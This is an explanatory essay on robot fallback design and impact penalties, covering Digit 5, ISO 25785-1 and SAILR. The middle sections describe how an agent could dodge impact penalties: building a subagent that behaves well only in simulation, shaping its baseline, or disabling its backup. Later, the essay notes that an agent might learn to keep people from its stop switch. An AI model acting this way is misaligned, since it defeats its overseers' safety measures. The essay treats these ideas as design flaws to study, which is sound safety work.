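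Agility did not consider these measures enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit it deployed worked behind barriers. The barriers created a commercial problem. Agility's chief business officer, Daniel Diez, told Bloomberg that a warehouse cannot hold 150 robots if each needs plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 (presumably feet) (*Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, Bloomberg report in Claims Journal, 2026).

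### Digit 5: avoid, stop or sit

On 15 September 2026, Agility unveiled Digit 5, which it designed to work without barriers. The company calls this "cooperatively safe". Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, defined the term at a 2025 trade show as a robot and a person sharing a space without touching the same things. Wise said there were "zero" such humanoids at the time (Tech Briefs, 2025).

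When Digit 5 detects a person, it can walk around them, stand still or sit down. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes Agility's promotional video, in which the robot drops to its knees as somebody comes round a corner. Lights and sounds also warn people of what the robot is about to do.

This requires several components to work in sequence. AI software running on an NVIDIA IGX Thor computer searches data from cameras and other sensors for people. If someone comes too close, a separate safety controller triggers one of the responses, and the robot's legs carry it out.

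The arrangement resembles a Simplex design, but the pendulum's decision module needed only four measured numbers, while Digit's safety controller relies on AI software to detect whether a person is nearby. If that software mistakes a crouching worker for a box, the controller receives no signal to act. Agility acknowledges this difficulty and wants developers to measure how often such models fail and why, and to keep checking them after deployment because their performance can drift.

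Sitting down takes time, so the robot has to detect people while they are far enough away. Suppose a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, the software takes half a second to recognise them, and sitting takes two seconds. The person covers 4 metres in that time, so the robot has to detect them at 6 metres to be seated while they are still 2 metres away, beyond the reach of a fall. These timings are invented, but with any similar ones, a person who steps round a corner 3 metres away reaches the robot before it has finished sitting down. Standing still would be quicker, but a standing robot can fall.

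Sensors mounted in the building could detect what is round the corner. Koetsier (2026), in *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One*, reports that Agility is working with FORT Robotics to supply Digit with information from beyond its own sensors, and to give managers a pendant that stops a robot at once. External sensing makes the robot depend on communication again, and that dependence made the earlier Digit fall. The onboard controller should now make a lost link less dangerous, provided that the robot responds with a controlled stop.

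### What inspectors have approved

Most of what is publicly known about Digit 5's safety comes from Agility. The company expects the robot to carry the CE mark required for sale in the European Union. It plans early access in the first half of 2027 and general availability by the end of that year. techAU points out that the robot has yet to ship or be certified.

An earlier version of Digit passed an inspection at an online retailer's warehouse, according to Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype*. A test laboratory recognised by OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, checked the robot for mechanical, electrical and interaction hazards. The article says such evaluations apply to one site, so its description of Digit as a "regulatory-approved asset" is too broad. Agility also kept the inspected robot behind barriers, so the result is little evidence about a robot that has to notice people and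 sit down in time.

NVIDIA's part in the design does not settle the matter either. NVIDIA lists six certification bodies that recognise its inspection laboratory as part of their own process, but their recognition does not certify any particular robot. Halos Core, NVIDIA's robot safety software, was still in early access for IGX computers when the company announced it. The company's safety work comes largely from self-driving cars, and Humanoid.guide's *NVIDIA Halos safety platform adds Agility Digit as first adopter* says the more relevant test is how much of that work will transfer to legged machines.

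### A standard for robots that have to balance

No existing international standard was written for this kind of machine. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is drafting one, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". The draft defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots.

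The robots in the new category all risk falling when the power fails. The committee chose this property because it could not easily agree on what a humanoid is. Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that the number of arms and legs varies too much, and some humanoids have wheels.

The draft applies only to workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it does not cover robots in homes or shops. It also excludes drones, road vehicles, exoskeletons and robots whose speed and direction a person controls throughout. A planned second part will cover installing the robots for particular jobs, which matters for sitting because the floor space around the robot depends on the site.

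ISO approved the project in May 2025, and more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on it. By June 2026 it had reached the committee draft stage, when committee members comment on the text. Franklin expects publication around May 2028. A parallel project to adopt the standard in Europe began in January 2026, according to DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability*.

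If both schedules hold, Digit 5 will go on general sale several months before the standard exists. Agility may still meet most of the standard's requirements, because it is helping to write them. Kevin Reese, an Agility employee, and a representative of Boston Dynamics, which also makes legged robots, are among the leaders of the US delegation. The committee needs people who have built such machines, but they also have a commercial interest in the requirements.

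### Falling on purpose

A robot that cannot stay upright or sit down may still be able to control how it falls. Neura Robotics, a German company, makes a two-legged robot called 4NE1 that weighs 80 kg. If a knee joint stops responding, the robot tries to recover its balance. If that fails, it collapses onto itself "like an imploding building", as Mint paraphrases the founder, David Reger. This describes the design rather than a test result, but the idea is sensible, because a robot that folds up where it stands covers less floor than one that topples at full length.

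Folding also reduces the impact. If a toppling robot of Digit 5's weight lowers its centre of mass by 0.8 metres, it releases about 1,000 joules, most of which goes into the collision with the floor or a person. If its leg motors brake the first 0.5 metres of the descent, only the last 0.3 metres, or about 380 joules, contributes to the collision. Long and colleagues use a cruder version of this, motor damping, when an upright stop looks infeasible.

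Engineers can train a falling policy by reinforcement learning in simulation, starting it from postures in which a fall is unavoidable. A simple reward for one fall would be

−Σᵢ wᵢ · Fᵢ − λ · R

Here Fᵢ is the largest force on body part i, and wᵢ is high for fragile parts such as the head and low for padded ones. R is the distance from the robot's feet to the furthest point that it hits, and λ is the weight given to this distance. With λ at zero, the policy is trained only to limit damage to the robot. It might learn to throw out an arm or roll across the floor, which spreads the impact over time but could strike somebody nearby. A larger λ favours a compact collapse, which may do more damage to the hips and knees. Tests that measure only damage to the robot would therefore not detect the risk to people nearby.

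Timing is difficult too. The pole released at 5 degrees leans by only 11 degrees after half a second but by more than 40 after a full second, so a falling policy has to start while the fall still looks mild. But if it starts too readily, it will drop the robot to the floor when a quick step would have saved it.

### Sitting down with a broken knee

To sit down, a robot has to keep its centre of mass over its feet while it bends its legs, and it needs measurements of its joint angles and tilt. It also needs a clear patch of floor, which may be hard to find between a conveyor belt and a pallet. Digit 5 can lift 22.7 kg. Holding that load half a metre in front of the robot moves the combined centre of mass forward by about 7 cm, so a sitting routine that works with empty hands may tip a loaded robot over.

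Sitting down takes more knee torque than standing. Suppose each leg carries half of Digit 5's weight. If the knee is 3 cm to one side of the line along which the weight acts, as in a nearly straight leg, its motor must supply about 19 newton-metres. In a deep squat the offset might be 20 cm, which would require about 127 newton-metres. A weakened knee motor could therefore hold the robot upright but give way halfway down. For that fault, standing still and calling for help might be the better response, as long as the battery lasts.

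An independent safety controller protects against bugs in the main software, but it does not remove this problem, because both controllers send their commands to the same legs. Suppose walking fails once in 1,000 hours, and sitting fails once in 1,000 attempts for unrelated reasons. Both then fail together about once in a million hours. But if one walking failure in ten comes from a faulty knee that also prevents sitting, both fail about once in 10,000 hours, which is 100 times as often. Making the sitting routine more reliable would hardly change that figure.

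Designers can rank fallbacks so that the robot uses a lower-ranked one when a higher-ranked one is unavailable. This example combines Digit 5's three responses with a collapse like 4NE1's and a power cut.

| Fallback | What still has to work |
|---|---|
| Walk around the person | Detection of people, balance, leg motors and a free route |
| Stand still | Balance, leg motors and the battery |
| Sit down | Balance, strong knees and free floor |
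| Collapse on the spot | Enough leg motors to slow the descent |
| Cut the power | Nothing |

Cutting the power is always possible because it depends on nothing else, but the result depends on the robot's posture. It is harmless once the robot has sat down. If every earlier fallback has failed, the robot is probably still standing, so cutting the power makes it fall. Michele Silva, of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore, told Mint that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you".

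Some companies avoid the problem by leaving out the legs. Dexmate, in California, builds robots with long arms on a wheeled base that holds the battery and electronics, which keeps the centre of mass low. "It will not fall," its co-founder Yuzhe Qin said. Such a robot can stay upright through a category 0 stop in most postures, which training cannot guarantee for a walking biped.

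## Putting a backup controller in place of the null action

When the stepwise inaction baseline uses a noop as its reference, it penalises a driving agent for every crash the agent avoids. After other researchers pointed this out, Turner blamed the simulation rather than the baseline, and suggested that the inaction rollouts need a more suitable policy than a noop. Engineers who build safety filters have already written such policies, called backup controllers, for machines that have to abandon their task, so one proposal is to define inaction as running the backup controller.

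Replacing the null action with a backup controller would also define inaction for a real machine, because a braking or hovering routine is a specific program that a simulator can run.

### Two simulations that differ by one action

Let Bₖ(s) be the state that the machine and its surroundings reach if they start in state s and the backup controller runs for k time steps. At each step, the agent then receives

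r(sₜ, aₜ) − β · d(Bₖ(sₜ₊₁) ; Bₖ₊₁(sₜ))

The penalty compares the baseline Bₖ₊₁(sₜ), the result of starting the backup controller now, with Bₖ(sₜ₊₁), the result of acting once and then starting the backup controller. Both simulations end at the same time. Naiff and Goel write inaction rollouts in the same way, but with the noop in place of the backup controller.

The car is driving at 20 m/s towards a wall 50 metres away. If it brakes fully now, it stops 10 metres short of the wall. If it holds its speed for 0.1 seconds and then brakes, it stops 8 metres short. The penalty for holding its speed is based on this 2-metre difference. If the default is the noop instead of braking, the car hits the wall in both simulations, even if its one action was to brake.

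Model Predictive Shielding already simulates "act once, then backup" in every control cycle. It also gets "backup now" with almost no extra computation, because the previous cycle's simulation started the backup from what is now the current state. But a filter that checks for collisions only needs to predict the car and the obstacles, while an impact penalty is supposed to cover things that nobody listed, so its simulator also has to predict the coffee and the traffic.

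A backup controller can also reduce a problem that Lindner and colleagues describe. In an environment that is very sensitive to small disturbances, almost any action leads to a different future from inaction, so almost any action gets a high penalty. The agent then either does nothing or, if the designers lower β, is hardly restrained. An inverted pendulum is this sensitive under a noop, because a small nudge can decide which way the pole falls. Under the backup controller, the pole ends up upright with or without the nudge, so the penalty for the nudge is almost zero. This works only for the quantities that the backup controls, not for the weather or other drivers.

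The two simulations also need the same gusts of wind and the same pedestrians, or the penalty will reflect chance differences between them. A simulator can do this by reusing its random seed, the number that fixes all its chance events. Krakovna has proposed this but said on AXRP that it is unclear how the method would carry over to the real world.

### The winding road again

In the earlier example, the people and the car were worth 100, the coffee 5 and the flow of traffic 10. Finishing the trip earned 50, and β was 1. The noop reduced all three values to 0, and when every difference counted, the agent scored best by crashing.

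If the backup controller instead brakes the car to a stop, the people and the coffee survive but the stationary car blocks the road, so the baseline values are 100, 5 and 0.

| What the agent does | Score if only losses count | Score if all differences count |
|---|---|---|
| Drives carefully | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 10 = 40 |
| Drives and spills the coffee | 50 − 5 = 45 | 50 − 15 = 35 |
| Crawls along and blocks traffic | 50 − 0 = 50 | 50 − 0 = 50 |
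| Brakes to a stop | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Crashes | 0 − 105 = −105 | 0 − 105 = −105 |

Crashing is now the worst option, and it gets worse as the value of the people in the car rises. The score for careful driving no longer depends on that value. Spilling the coffee lowers the score by 5, as it should. A wider range of β also works. When all differences count, careful driving beats stopping for any β below 5, whereas before, it beat crashing only for β below about 0.43.

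The remaining problem is that the agent incurs no penalty for blocking traffic, because the baseline car would have blocked it too. If the penalty counts all differences from the baseline, the agent is penalised for letting traffic flow and does best by crawling.

The table treats the whole road as one decision. In the stepwise version, both simulations end with a stationary car, so the penalty for each step of careful driving is only the value of the traffic that gets through before the simulated stop. If that value is spread evenly along the road, the penalties add up to the same 10.

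A lane-keeping controller gives a better baseline of 100, 5 and 10. Careful driving then scores 50, spilling the coffee 45, blocking traffic 40, stopping −10 and crashing −115, whichever differences count. A designer would want this order. But a controller that can follow a winding road in traffic already does much of the task that the learned controller was meant to do. Krakovna and colleagues foresaw this difficulty when they considered road-following as a default. A lane-keeping controller also never turns off at the destination, so a fuller measure of impact would penalise the car for doing so.

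### Safe is not the same as neutral

On the AXRP podcast, Krakovna defined interference in a way that works for any baseline policy. An agent has no incentive to interfere if following the baseline policy is its best course when it has no task reward. If the baseline is a noop in a gridworld, an agent without a task leaves the sushi alone. If the baseline is braking a car, an agent without a task should stop wherever it is, so the definition doesn't count a robotaxi stopped in the middle lane of a ring road as interfering.

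A penalty that used braking as its baseline would have been zero for the Waymo that delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. If the penalty counted all differences from that baseline, it would have penalised the car for moving out of the ambulance's way.

Lindner and colleagues want a baseline policy that harms neither the environment nor the machine. A backup controller usually meets this standard only for the harms that its designers specified, and it may do other damage to prevent them. The learned controller can then damage the same things without incurring the impact penalty. Suppose a humanoid robot is carrying a crate of glasses, and its backup is to drop to its knees, which would break the glasses. The robot could then break them in any other way without penalty. Replacing a gentle backup with a more drastic one might make the robot safer for people nearby, but it would weaken the impact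 penalty.

### Two good backups can give different penalties

A machine may have several safe backups, and the penalty depends on which one the designers pick. Suppose a drone flies 3 kilometres to deliver a parcel, and d is the distance between the drone's final positions in the two simulations. If the backup is to hover, every metre flown moves the hovering point by a metre, so the penalties add up to 3,000. If the backup is to fly back to the launch pad, both simulations end there and the total is zero, as long as the battery lasts.

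Both figures are correct. The impact penalty counts distance travelled if the baseline is hovering, but only what the drone cannot undo by flying home if the baseline is returning. Similarly, if the baseline were a reset policy that tidied a whole room, only changes the policy could not reverse would count. A designer who chose between hovering and returning on safety grounds alone would therefore also be deciding, perhaps without noticing, what the impact penalty measures.

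For the car on the winding road, pulling over may be the best choice. It leaves the people, the coffee and the traffic unharmed, so it gives the same scores as lane-keeping for the first four rows of options and for the crash. It also does not include the trip. But it requires a place to pull over and a car that can still find one.

### When the backup cannot succeed

A backup controller makes a poor baseline outside its recoverable set. If the car is 39 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, full braking ends in a collision at 3.2 m/s. Holding its speed for 0.1 seconds before braking raises the collision speed to 5.5 m/s. The penalty still favours braking immediately, since the slower collision does less damage. But if the coffee would spill in either collision, the penalty doesn't count the spill, just as it didn't when the noop was the baseline.

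It makes sense to use the penalty only with a safety filter, which can keep the machine inside the recoverable set. The filter and the penalty both depend on the same prediction of how the car brakes, so they are not independent protections. On a slippery road, the filter acts too late, and the penalty is measured from a stop the car could not make.

gatekeeper adds a difficulty. When its robot is halfway between the side pocket and the goal, the backup could drive it into the obstacle, so the baseline there can be a collision even though nothing has gone wrong.

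### How an agent can lower its own penalty

An agent can influence the baseline by choosing where it goes. Suppose the car's backup is to pull into a lay-by if it can reach one and otherwise stop in its lane. While a lay-by is within reach, the baseline includes flowing traffic, and crawling is penalised. On the step that puts the last lay-by out of reach, "backup now" would leave the road clear but "act once, then backup" would block it, so the agent is penalised by up to 10. After that, the baseline includes a blocked road. The agent has already been penalised for blocking traffic, whether or not it does so, and has no further reason to keep traffic moving.

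Stuart Armstrong found a more general way around these penalties, described in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*. In Armstrong's gridworld, a robot earns a reward when any robot reaches a blue button. It can assemble a second robot, or subagent, from three parts lying next to it. The impact penalty, a simple form of attainable utility, measures changes in how soon the first robot could reach a red button.

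The first robot assembles the second without legs and programs it to wait for two turns and then do whatever earns the reward. Then it attaches the legs. It incurs no penalty for any of this, because at every point it could still have gone straight to the red button in the same number of moves. From then on it takes the noop forever. The stepwise penalty for a noop is always zero, so the second robot can take any action without adding to the penalty.

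Defining inaction as running the backup controller does not close this loophole, because the penalty for running the backup is also zero by definition. For example, a humanoid could start another machine and then sit down without penalty.

Armstrong also considered rollouts that follow some other policy. The second robot can then be programmed to protect the first robot's access to the red button as long as the first robot follows the rollout policy, and to do anything otherwise. It behaves well in the simulation, where the first robot follows that policy, but can do anything in reality, where the first robot takes noops. This trick fails if the same policy is used both as the alternative to the agent's action and as the rollout policy, because the second robot can then no longer distinguish the simulation from reality.

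The formula at the start of this section uses the backup controller both in the rollouts and as the action that each action is compared with, so it is safe from this version of the trick. If a designer followed Turner's suggestion literally, changing the rollouts but still comparing each action with a noop, the agent could use the trick.

Even with the same policy in both places, the second robot faces looser restrictions than the first. The first must not make it easier for itself to reach the red button, while the second only has to avoid causing the change that the penalty measures. Armstrong concludes that subagents let an agent become more powerful than such a penalty would allow, but not weaker. Subagents therefore undermine relative reachability less than attainable utility, because relative reachability penalises only lost options.

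In comments on Armstrong's *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*, Krakovna suggested that designers could pick auxiliary goals that a second robot would certainly achieve, so that the robot would show up in the rollouts. Armstrong answered that the penalty for building the second robot must also exceed the penalty for doing the task safely, or building it remains the better choice.

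Krakovna pointed out that the winding road gives an agent a reason to build a subagent. With a noop baseline, the agent is penalised each time it turns the wheel, and it can avoid this by having a subagent steer instead. A backup that can handle the bends removes most of this incentive, which favours the proposal.

The agent does not need spare parts either. Naiff and Goel note that it could persuade a person to act for it. It could also restrict itself. In Armstrong's example, a robot that makes itself unable to turn can walk past the red button without gaining access to it. Similarly, with a backup baseline, the agent could alter what the backup can do by changing the machine, such as by running down a drone's battery until it can no longer fly home. Keeping the backup's code out of the agent's reach would not prevent this, because the agent necessarily controls the machine that the code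 runs on.

### Red lights and open doors

With a stepwise noop baseline, the car had no reason to brake at the red light. A braking backup gives it one. Accelerating incurs no penalty as long as the simulated backup can still stop the car in time. The penalty comes when the car passes the last point from which it can stop, which at 20 m/s is 40 metres before the crossing. At that point, "backup now" spares the pedestrian, but "act once, then backup" does not if the action is to keep driving. The agent can avoid the penalty by braking there.

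A backup helps with a delayed effect only if it prevents that effect, as braking does. In another of Vika's examples, a robot has to open the front door to go to the shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind may knock over a vase. The robot is penalised for this when it opens the door, and shutting the door afterwards does not cancel the penalty. A household robot's backup would probably be to stand still or sit down, neither of which shuts the door. Its designers could write a backup that shuts doors, but they would also have to add taps, ovens and garden gates, and an impact penalty is meant to make such a list unnecessary.

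Naiff and Goel suggest a compromise in which the agent commits to a multi-step plan, and the penalty compares the whole plan with inaction. With a backup controller, the comparison is between "backup now" and "follow the plan, then backup", which is the kind of trajectory gatekeeper simulates. A plan that opens the door and shuts it again has little impact. But the agent may also put the vase back on the conveyor belt within the same plan, because the incentive to offset comes back for as long as the plan lasts. Naiff and Goel think this may be tolerable over short periods. Over long periods, other people will have made decisions based on what the agent did, and undoing it could do serious harm.

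Comparing the outcome with that of a backup running from the start of the episode would fully restore both incentives, no matter how long ago the agent opened the door or rescued the vase.

### Baselines that start from normal behaviour

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah has proposed that people naturally judge an agent's impact against what they expected it to do. Measured against a noop, every driver would have a huge impact all the time by not passing out at the wheel. Measured against expectations, ordinary driving has almost no impact, while passing out has a large one. People expect the car on the winding road to be driven carefully, so this baseline gives the same scores as lane-keeping. It also covers the traffic without anyone having to write a controller.

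Shah offered this as an account of what people mean by impact and took no firm view on whether it would work as a penalty. An agent would need to know what people expect, and people often disagree or have no definite expectation. This is less of a problem for driving, where law and custom have produced fairly detailed expectations, than it would be for a new kind of household robot.

George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, turn expected behaviour into a number. They call the action that norms require of an agent its "move de rigueur". Their measure asks how much room a robot leaves somebody else compared with the room it would have left by making that move:

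(V_expected − V_actual) / V_expected

V is the volume of the other person's feasible actions, meaning the accelerations that would not lead to a collision within a short time. Suppose a pedestrian has 100 possible movements, 80 of which would avoid a collision if the robot moved as expected. If the robot instead cuts across the pedestrian's path and leaves only 20, the score is (80 − 20)/80, or 0.75. If it gives way and leaves 90, the score is (80 − 90)/80, or −0.125, which George and colleagues call "courteous". A robot that makes the expected move always scores zero.

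*Feasible Action-Space Reduction as a Metric of Causal Responsibility* (George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, 2023) is an earlier version that applied the idea to a gridworld. The 2025 version handles continuous movement but treats each agent as a point mass. It measures only the effect on other agents' freedom to move, so it does not capture other effects, such as spilled coffee.

The expected move still has to be defined. George and colleagues' simplest suggestion is to keep the present speed and direction, which is a noop for a moving car and would take it off the winding road. For traffic, they point to responsibility-sensitive safety, a set of formal rules that prescribe a "proper response" for every vehicle. If all vehicles follow the rules, there are no collisions, and a vehicle that departs from its proper response is responsible for any collision that results. A proper response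 is much like a backup controller that other road users can rely on. Publishing a machine's backup so that people come to expect it might therefore make it a fairer baseline, although a robotaxi that blocks the road still delays an ambulance even if the crew expects it.

Armstrong and Levinstein's baseline, a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on, needs no policy. In the car example, the car stays in the garage, and the people, the coffee and the traffic are all fine. This baseline gives the same scores as lane-keeping and contains none of the task. It also handles the highway handover, where the ordinary inaction baseline fails, because the human would still be driving if nobody had switched the agent on.

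The never-deployed baseline suits a single short task better than a service that runs for years. After an hour, a simulator may be able to estimate what would have happened without one robotaxi. After two years, passengers have sold their cars and bus companies have changed their routes, so nobody can say what the city would look like without the fleet. An agent measured against a city without the fleet would also have a reason to offset everything that people had done in response to the fleet.

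### Defaults in theories of harm

Philosophers and lawyers face a similar question when they ask whether someone has caused harm. On the most widely accepted account, an action harms a person if the person would have been better off without it. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, instead compare the action with a default action or policy that the user of the measure chooses. The default might be a placebo when judging a drug, or standard clinical practice when judging a negligent doctor.

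Their measure of harm is the expected value of

max { 0 ; U(default) − U(actual) }

U is how well off the patient is. The measure counts only losses, like the first score column in the winding-road table, but it makes the comparison for each patient instead of on average.

Their example is a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest. The second cures 80% and kills 20%. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. Compared with no treatment, the first harms nobody, while the second harms the 10% of patients it kills who would have recovered on their own.

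These figures also show how much the measured harm depends on the default. Withholding treatment harms nobody compared with a placebo, but it harms 30% of patients compared with a standard policy of giving the first treatment, because survival falls from 80% to 50%. Both comparisons are legitimate, and they answer different questions. Medicine can choose between them because it has placebos and established standards of care, but roboticists have no equivalent of either for most machines.

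*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) replaces the default action with a default utility, a level of well-being that the actual outcome must fall below to count as harm. In one example, a waiter who gets no tip from Batman is harmed only if the default is receiving a tip. A default utility would suit the car, since a designer could specify that passengers should arrive dry and unhurt and that traffic should flow, without saying how a controller would achieve this. But the paper acknowledges that reasonable people can disagree about the right default, for instance in cases of euthanasia.

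Both accounts require knowledge of what is good for people, which researchers had hoped impact penalties could do without. Lindner and colleagues show how a penalty designed without that knowledge can fail. In their example, an agent running a chemical plant is penalised for the mass of waste released, compared with an idle plant, so it may choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of harmless waste. Idling is a safe and fairly neutral baseline for that plant, so a better backup controller would not correct the fault, which lies in what the penalty measures.

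### Scoring actions against a backup

In one setting, comparing "act once, then backup" with "backup now" already works. Wagener, Boots and Cheng (2021), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention*, use the comparison to decide when a backup controller should take over from an agent that is still learning. Their method is called SAILR. It calculates

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q(s, μ)

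Q(s, a) is the estimated risk of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes action a and the backup controller μ then runs. Later violations count for slightly less. Q(s, μ) is the estimated risk if the backup starts immediately. If Q(s, a) exceeds Q(s, μ) by more than a threshold η, the backup takes over.

Recovery RL and Leave No Trace instead compare a single risk estimate with a fixed limit. Suppose the backup has a 30% risk of failing from some state, and the agent proposes an action with a risk of 32%. A fixed limit of 30% would block the action, but SAILR with a threshold of 5% would allow it, because it is only 2 percentage points riskier than the backup. Where the backup is sure to fail, no action can be worse, so SAILR blocks nothing and the agent can look for an escape that the backup cannot find. Measuring risk relative to the backup also ensures that at least one action is always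 available, since the least risky action is never riskier than the backup.

During training, the learning algorithm treats an intervention as the end of the episode and records a reward of −1. The agent therefore learns to avoid interventions, and it never gets credit for what the backup does afterwards.

Wagener and colleagues prove that if the risk estimates are exact and the threshold η is zero, the combined system is at least as safe as the backup alone, starting from the usual starting states. The backup does not have to be safe everywhere. A positive threshold weakens the guarantee, because small risks accumulate. If later violations are discounted by 1% per step, a threshold of 0.001 can raise the total risk by as much as 0.1. The learned policy has a similar guarantee after the filter is removed, with a further allowance for imperfect training. It may earn less reward than the best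 possible policy, and the gap depends on how often the filter would have overridden that policy.

SAILR was tested on two simulated robots. The first earned rewards for moving quickly around a circle but had to stay inside an area smaller than the circle, and its backup controller braked it to a stop. The second was a half-cheetah, a two-legged running robot, which had to keep one part of its body within a certain range of heights. On the half-cheetah, SAILR caused orders of magnitude fewer violations during training than the comparison methods, and its final policies earned about as much reward as those from CPO, a standard method for learning under constraints.

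One version of the filter for the half-cheetah used a simple rule based on the predicted height one step ahead. It prevented every violation during training, but the policy was consistently unsafe once the filter was removed. Wagener and colleagues think this rule sometimes left the agent with no permitted action, so the agent could not learn to avoid interventions. Versions that planned several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without the filter.

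SAILR avoids most of the difficulties of a backup baseline because it measures only risk. Everyone involved agrees that a lower risk of violation is better, so the backup does not have to be neutral, and the agent is not penalized for being safer than the backup. Having several backups also helps, and Wagener and colleagues show how to combine them by using the lowest of their risk estimates for each action. An impact penalty has no such rule for combining a hover with a return to the launch pad, because neither is a better zero point in every respect. However, SAILR lacks the impact penalty's main attraction, since it protects a vase only if somebody has listed breaking it as a violation.

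The method also allows a backup that does something the agent cannot do itself, such as an external kill switch on a robot. The guarantees then also require that, in every state the agent can reach and where the switch might be used, the agent has an action that would keep the switch from being triggered.

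## Interrupting a robot: what runs when people withdraw control

SAILR trains its agent to avoid interventions, which makes sense when a program intervenes because it has calculated a danger. The same training would be bad if a person controlled the switch, because the agent could also avoid interventions by keeping the person away from the switch. People also take control away for reasons that the robot's sensors can't detect, such as a change of plan. When people can interrupt a robot, its designers have to decide who may do so, what the robot does next, and whether it has any reason to prevent the interruption.

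### Stopping in the middle of a handover

Suppose a robot arm is passing a 5 kg pot of hot soup to a cook when a supervisor presses "stop". The arm has at least four ways to end the handover.

| Exit | When it works | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the handover | The cook already has a firm grip | The arm continues the action that the supervisor wanted to end |
| Put the pot down | A clear surface is within reach | A hot pot swings past people who expect the arm to be still |
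| Hold still | The cook has not touched the pot yet | Fingers caught between pot and gripper stay caught |
| Release | The cook carries the whole weight | The pot falls |

When a robot arm hands a cook a pot of hot soup, the best response to an interruption changes within a second or two. Before the cook touches the pot, the arm should hold it or put it down. Once the cook has the full weight, the arm should let go, because holding on would make the two pull against each other.

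Cutting the power also leads to one of these exits, and which one depends on the gripper. A spring-closed gripper keeps holding the pot, while a suction gripper drops it when the vacuum pump stops. The stop categories for machines specify when the power goes off, but not where the pot should be by then.

Engineers have met this problem in much simpler machines. In A3's *Examining Robot Safety Standards*, a reader asks about a compressed-air machine that has to stop when somebody breaks a light beam. One type of valve holds the machine in position, but anyone it has already pinched stays pinched. Releasing the air would free the person, but the cylinders would slam when the air came back.

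In *Physical AI Safety*, an Automation World article, Gill-Lakhowal (2026) notes that physical actions are not atomic. In computing, an atomic operation either finishes or has no effect. A bank's software can cancel a half-finished transfer and restore both balances, but a robot that stops halfway through handing over a pot leaves it in mid-air. Gill-Lakhowal therefore asks automation teams to define approved exits before a robot starts work.

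Factories may already have some of these exits. PackML, a set of standard operating states for packaging machines, has separate commands for holding, stopping and aborting. ISA-88, a standard for batch production, also defines states for interrupted work, and many valves move to a "fail position" when they lose power or air. Gill-Lakhowal advises teams to check what these provisions cover, since a valve's fail position, for instance, does not help an arm that is holding soup.

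### Withdrawn authority and detected faults

Gill-Lakhowal also distinguishes withdrawn authority from a fault or a hazard, and points out that a safe action can still be unauthorised. For example, the supervisor may stop the handover because the soup was meant for another table, even though the arm is working properly and nobody is in danger.

The best exit depends on why the robot is stopping. After a fault, the robot may be unable to rely on its cameras or its elbow motor, so it needs an exit that depends on as few components as possible. When people merely withdraw its authority, everything still works, and the arm can take three seconds to set the pot down gently. But the arm makes those movements after somebody has told the robot to stop, so people need to have approved them beforehand.

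A single button gives the robot no information about why it was pressed. The supervisor may have pressed it because of the wrong table, or because a child has crawled under the counter where the arm would put the pot. One solution is to have separate signals for an immediate stop and an orderly exit. Robot workplaces already have two kinds of stop, but they differ mainly in what triggers them. Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics*, part of the company's workplace safety rules, requires every robot system to have a protective stop, usually triggered by safety sensors, and an independent emergency stop, triggered by a person. Both have to stop all robot motion, so neither would let the arm put the pot down.

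To test the exits, Gill-Lakhowal recommends withdrawing authorisation at random moments and comparing the robot's behaviour with the approved plan. If a handover lasts six seconds and the wrong exit would drop the pot during only 0.3 seconds of it, each random test has a 5% chance of landing in that window, and a team would need 59 tests for a 95% chance of hitting it at least once. Adding tests at the moments when the load changes hands would be quicker.

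The article also recommends that teams document who approved each exit, what authority the robot had throughout the action, and how quickly a withdrawal reaches the actuators. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026), a literature review by the head of a company called STATE16, suggests a similar record for every action that a learned model proposes. A program decides whether to authorise, modify or block the action, fall back, or escalate. A separate entry names the replacement, such as a safe stop, a backup controller or a human decision. Separating the decision from the replacement is useful because "block" alone would not specify what the arm should do with the pot.

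### Who may interrupt

Anyone within reach of a hot pot should be able to stop the robot arm, whether or not they work there. But a company may reasonably let only a few people change the robot's task.

Some industrial robots move only while a person gives permission. A worker standing near a moving robot holds an "enabling device", and the robot stops if the worker lets go. A3's *New Thinking in Machinery Safeguarding Strategy* explains that a simple on-off version is dangerous because it protects only people who release it, and many people tighten their grip when startled. Newer devices have three positions, so the robot stops whether the worker lets go or squeezes hard.

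Companies and governments have begun to ask for similar control over AI models in general. Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft* reports that Microsoft's AI head, Mustafa Suleyman, has announced a team to build subordinate, controllable systems. Gulf News' *AI’s kill switch* reports that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has asked experts for recommendations that include emergency shutoffs for the most advanced models. A shutoff lets people stop a model, but a model that controls a robot arm would also need an approved procedure for the arm to follow when the model is stopped.

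Even an office program can need a recovery policy for when people stop it. Gulf News gives the example of an AI agent that has sent a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the payment, so the business also has to find out whether the money has moved. Similarly, if a robot has just placed a crate on a moving conveyor belt, stopping the robot doesn't stop the crate.

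### Interruptions as a change of policy

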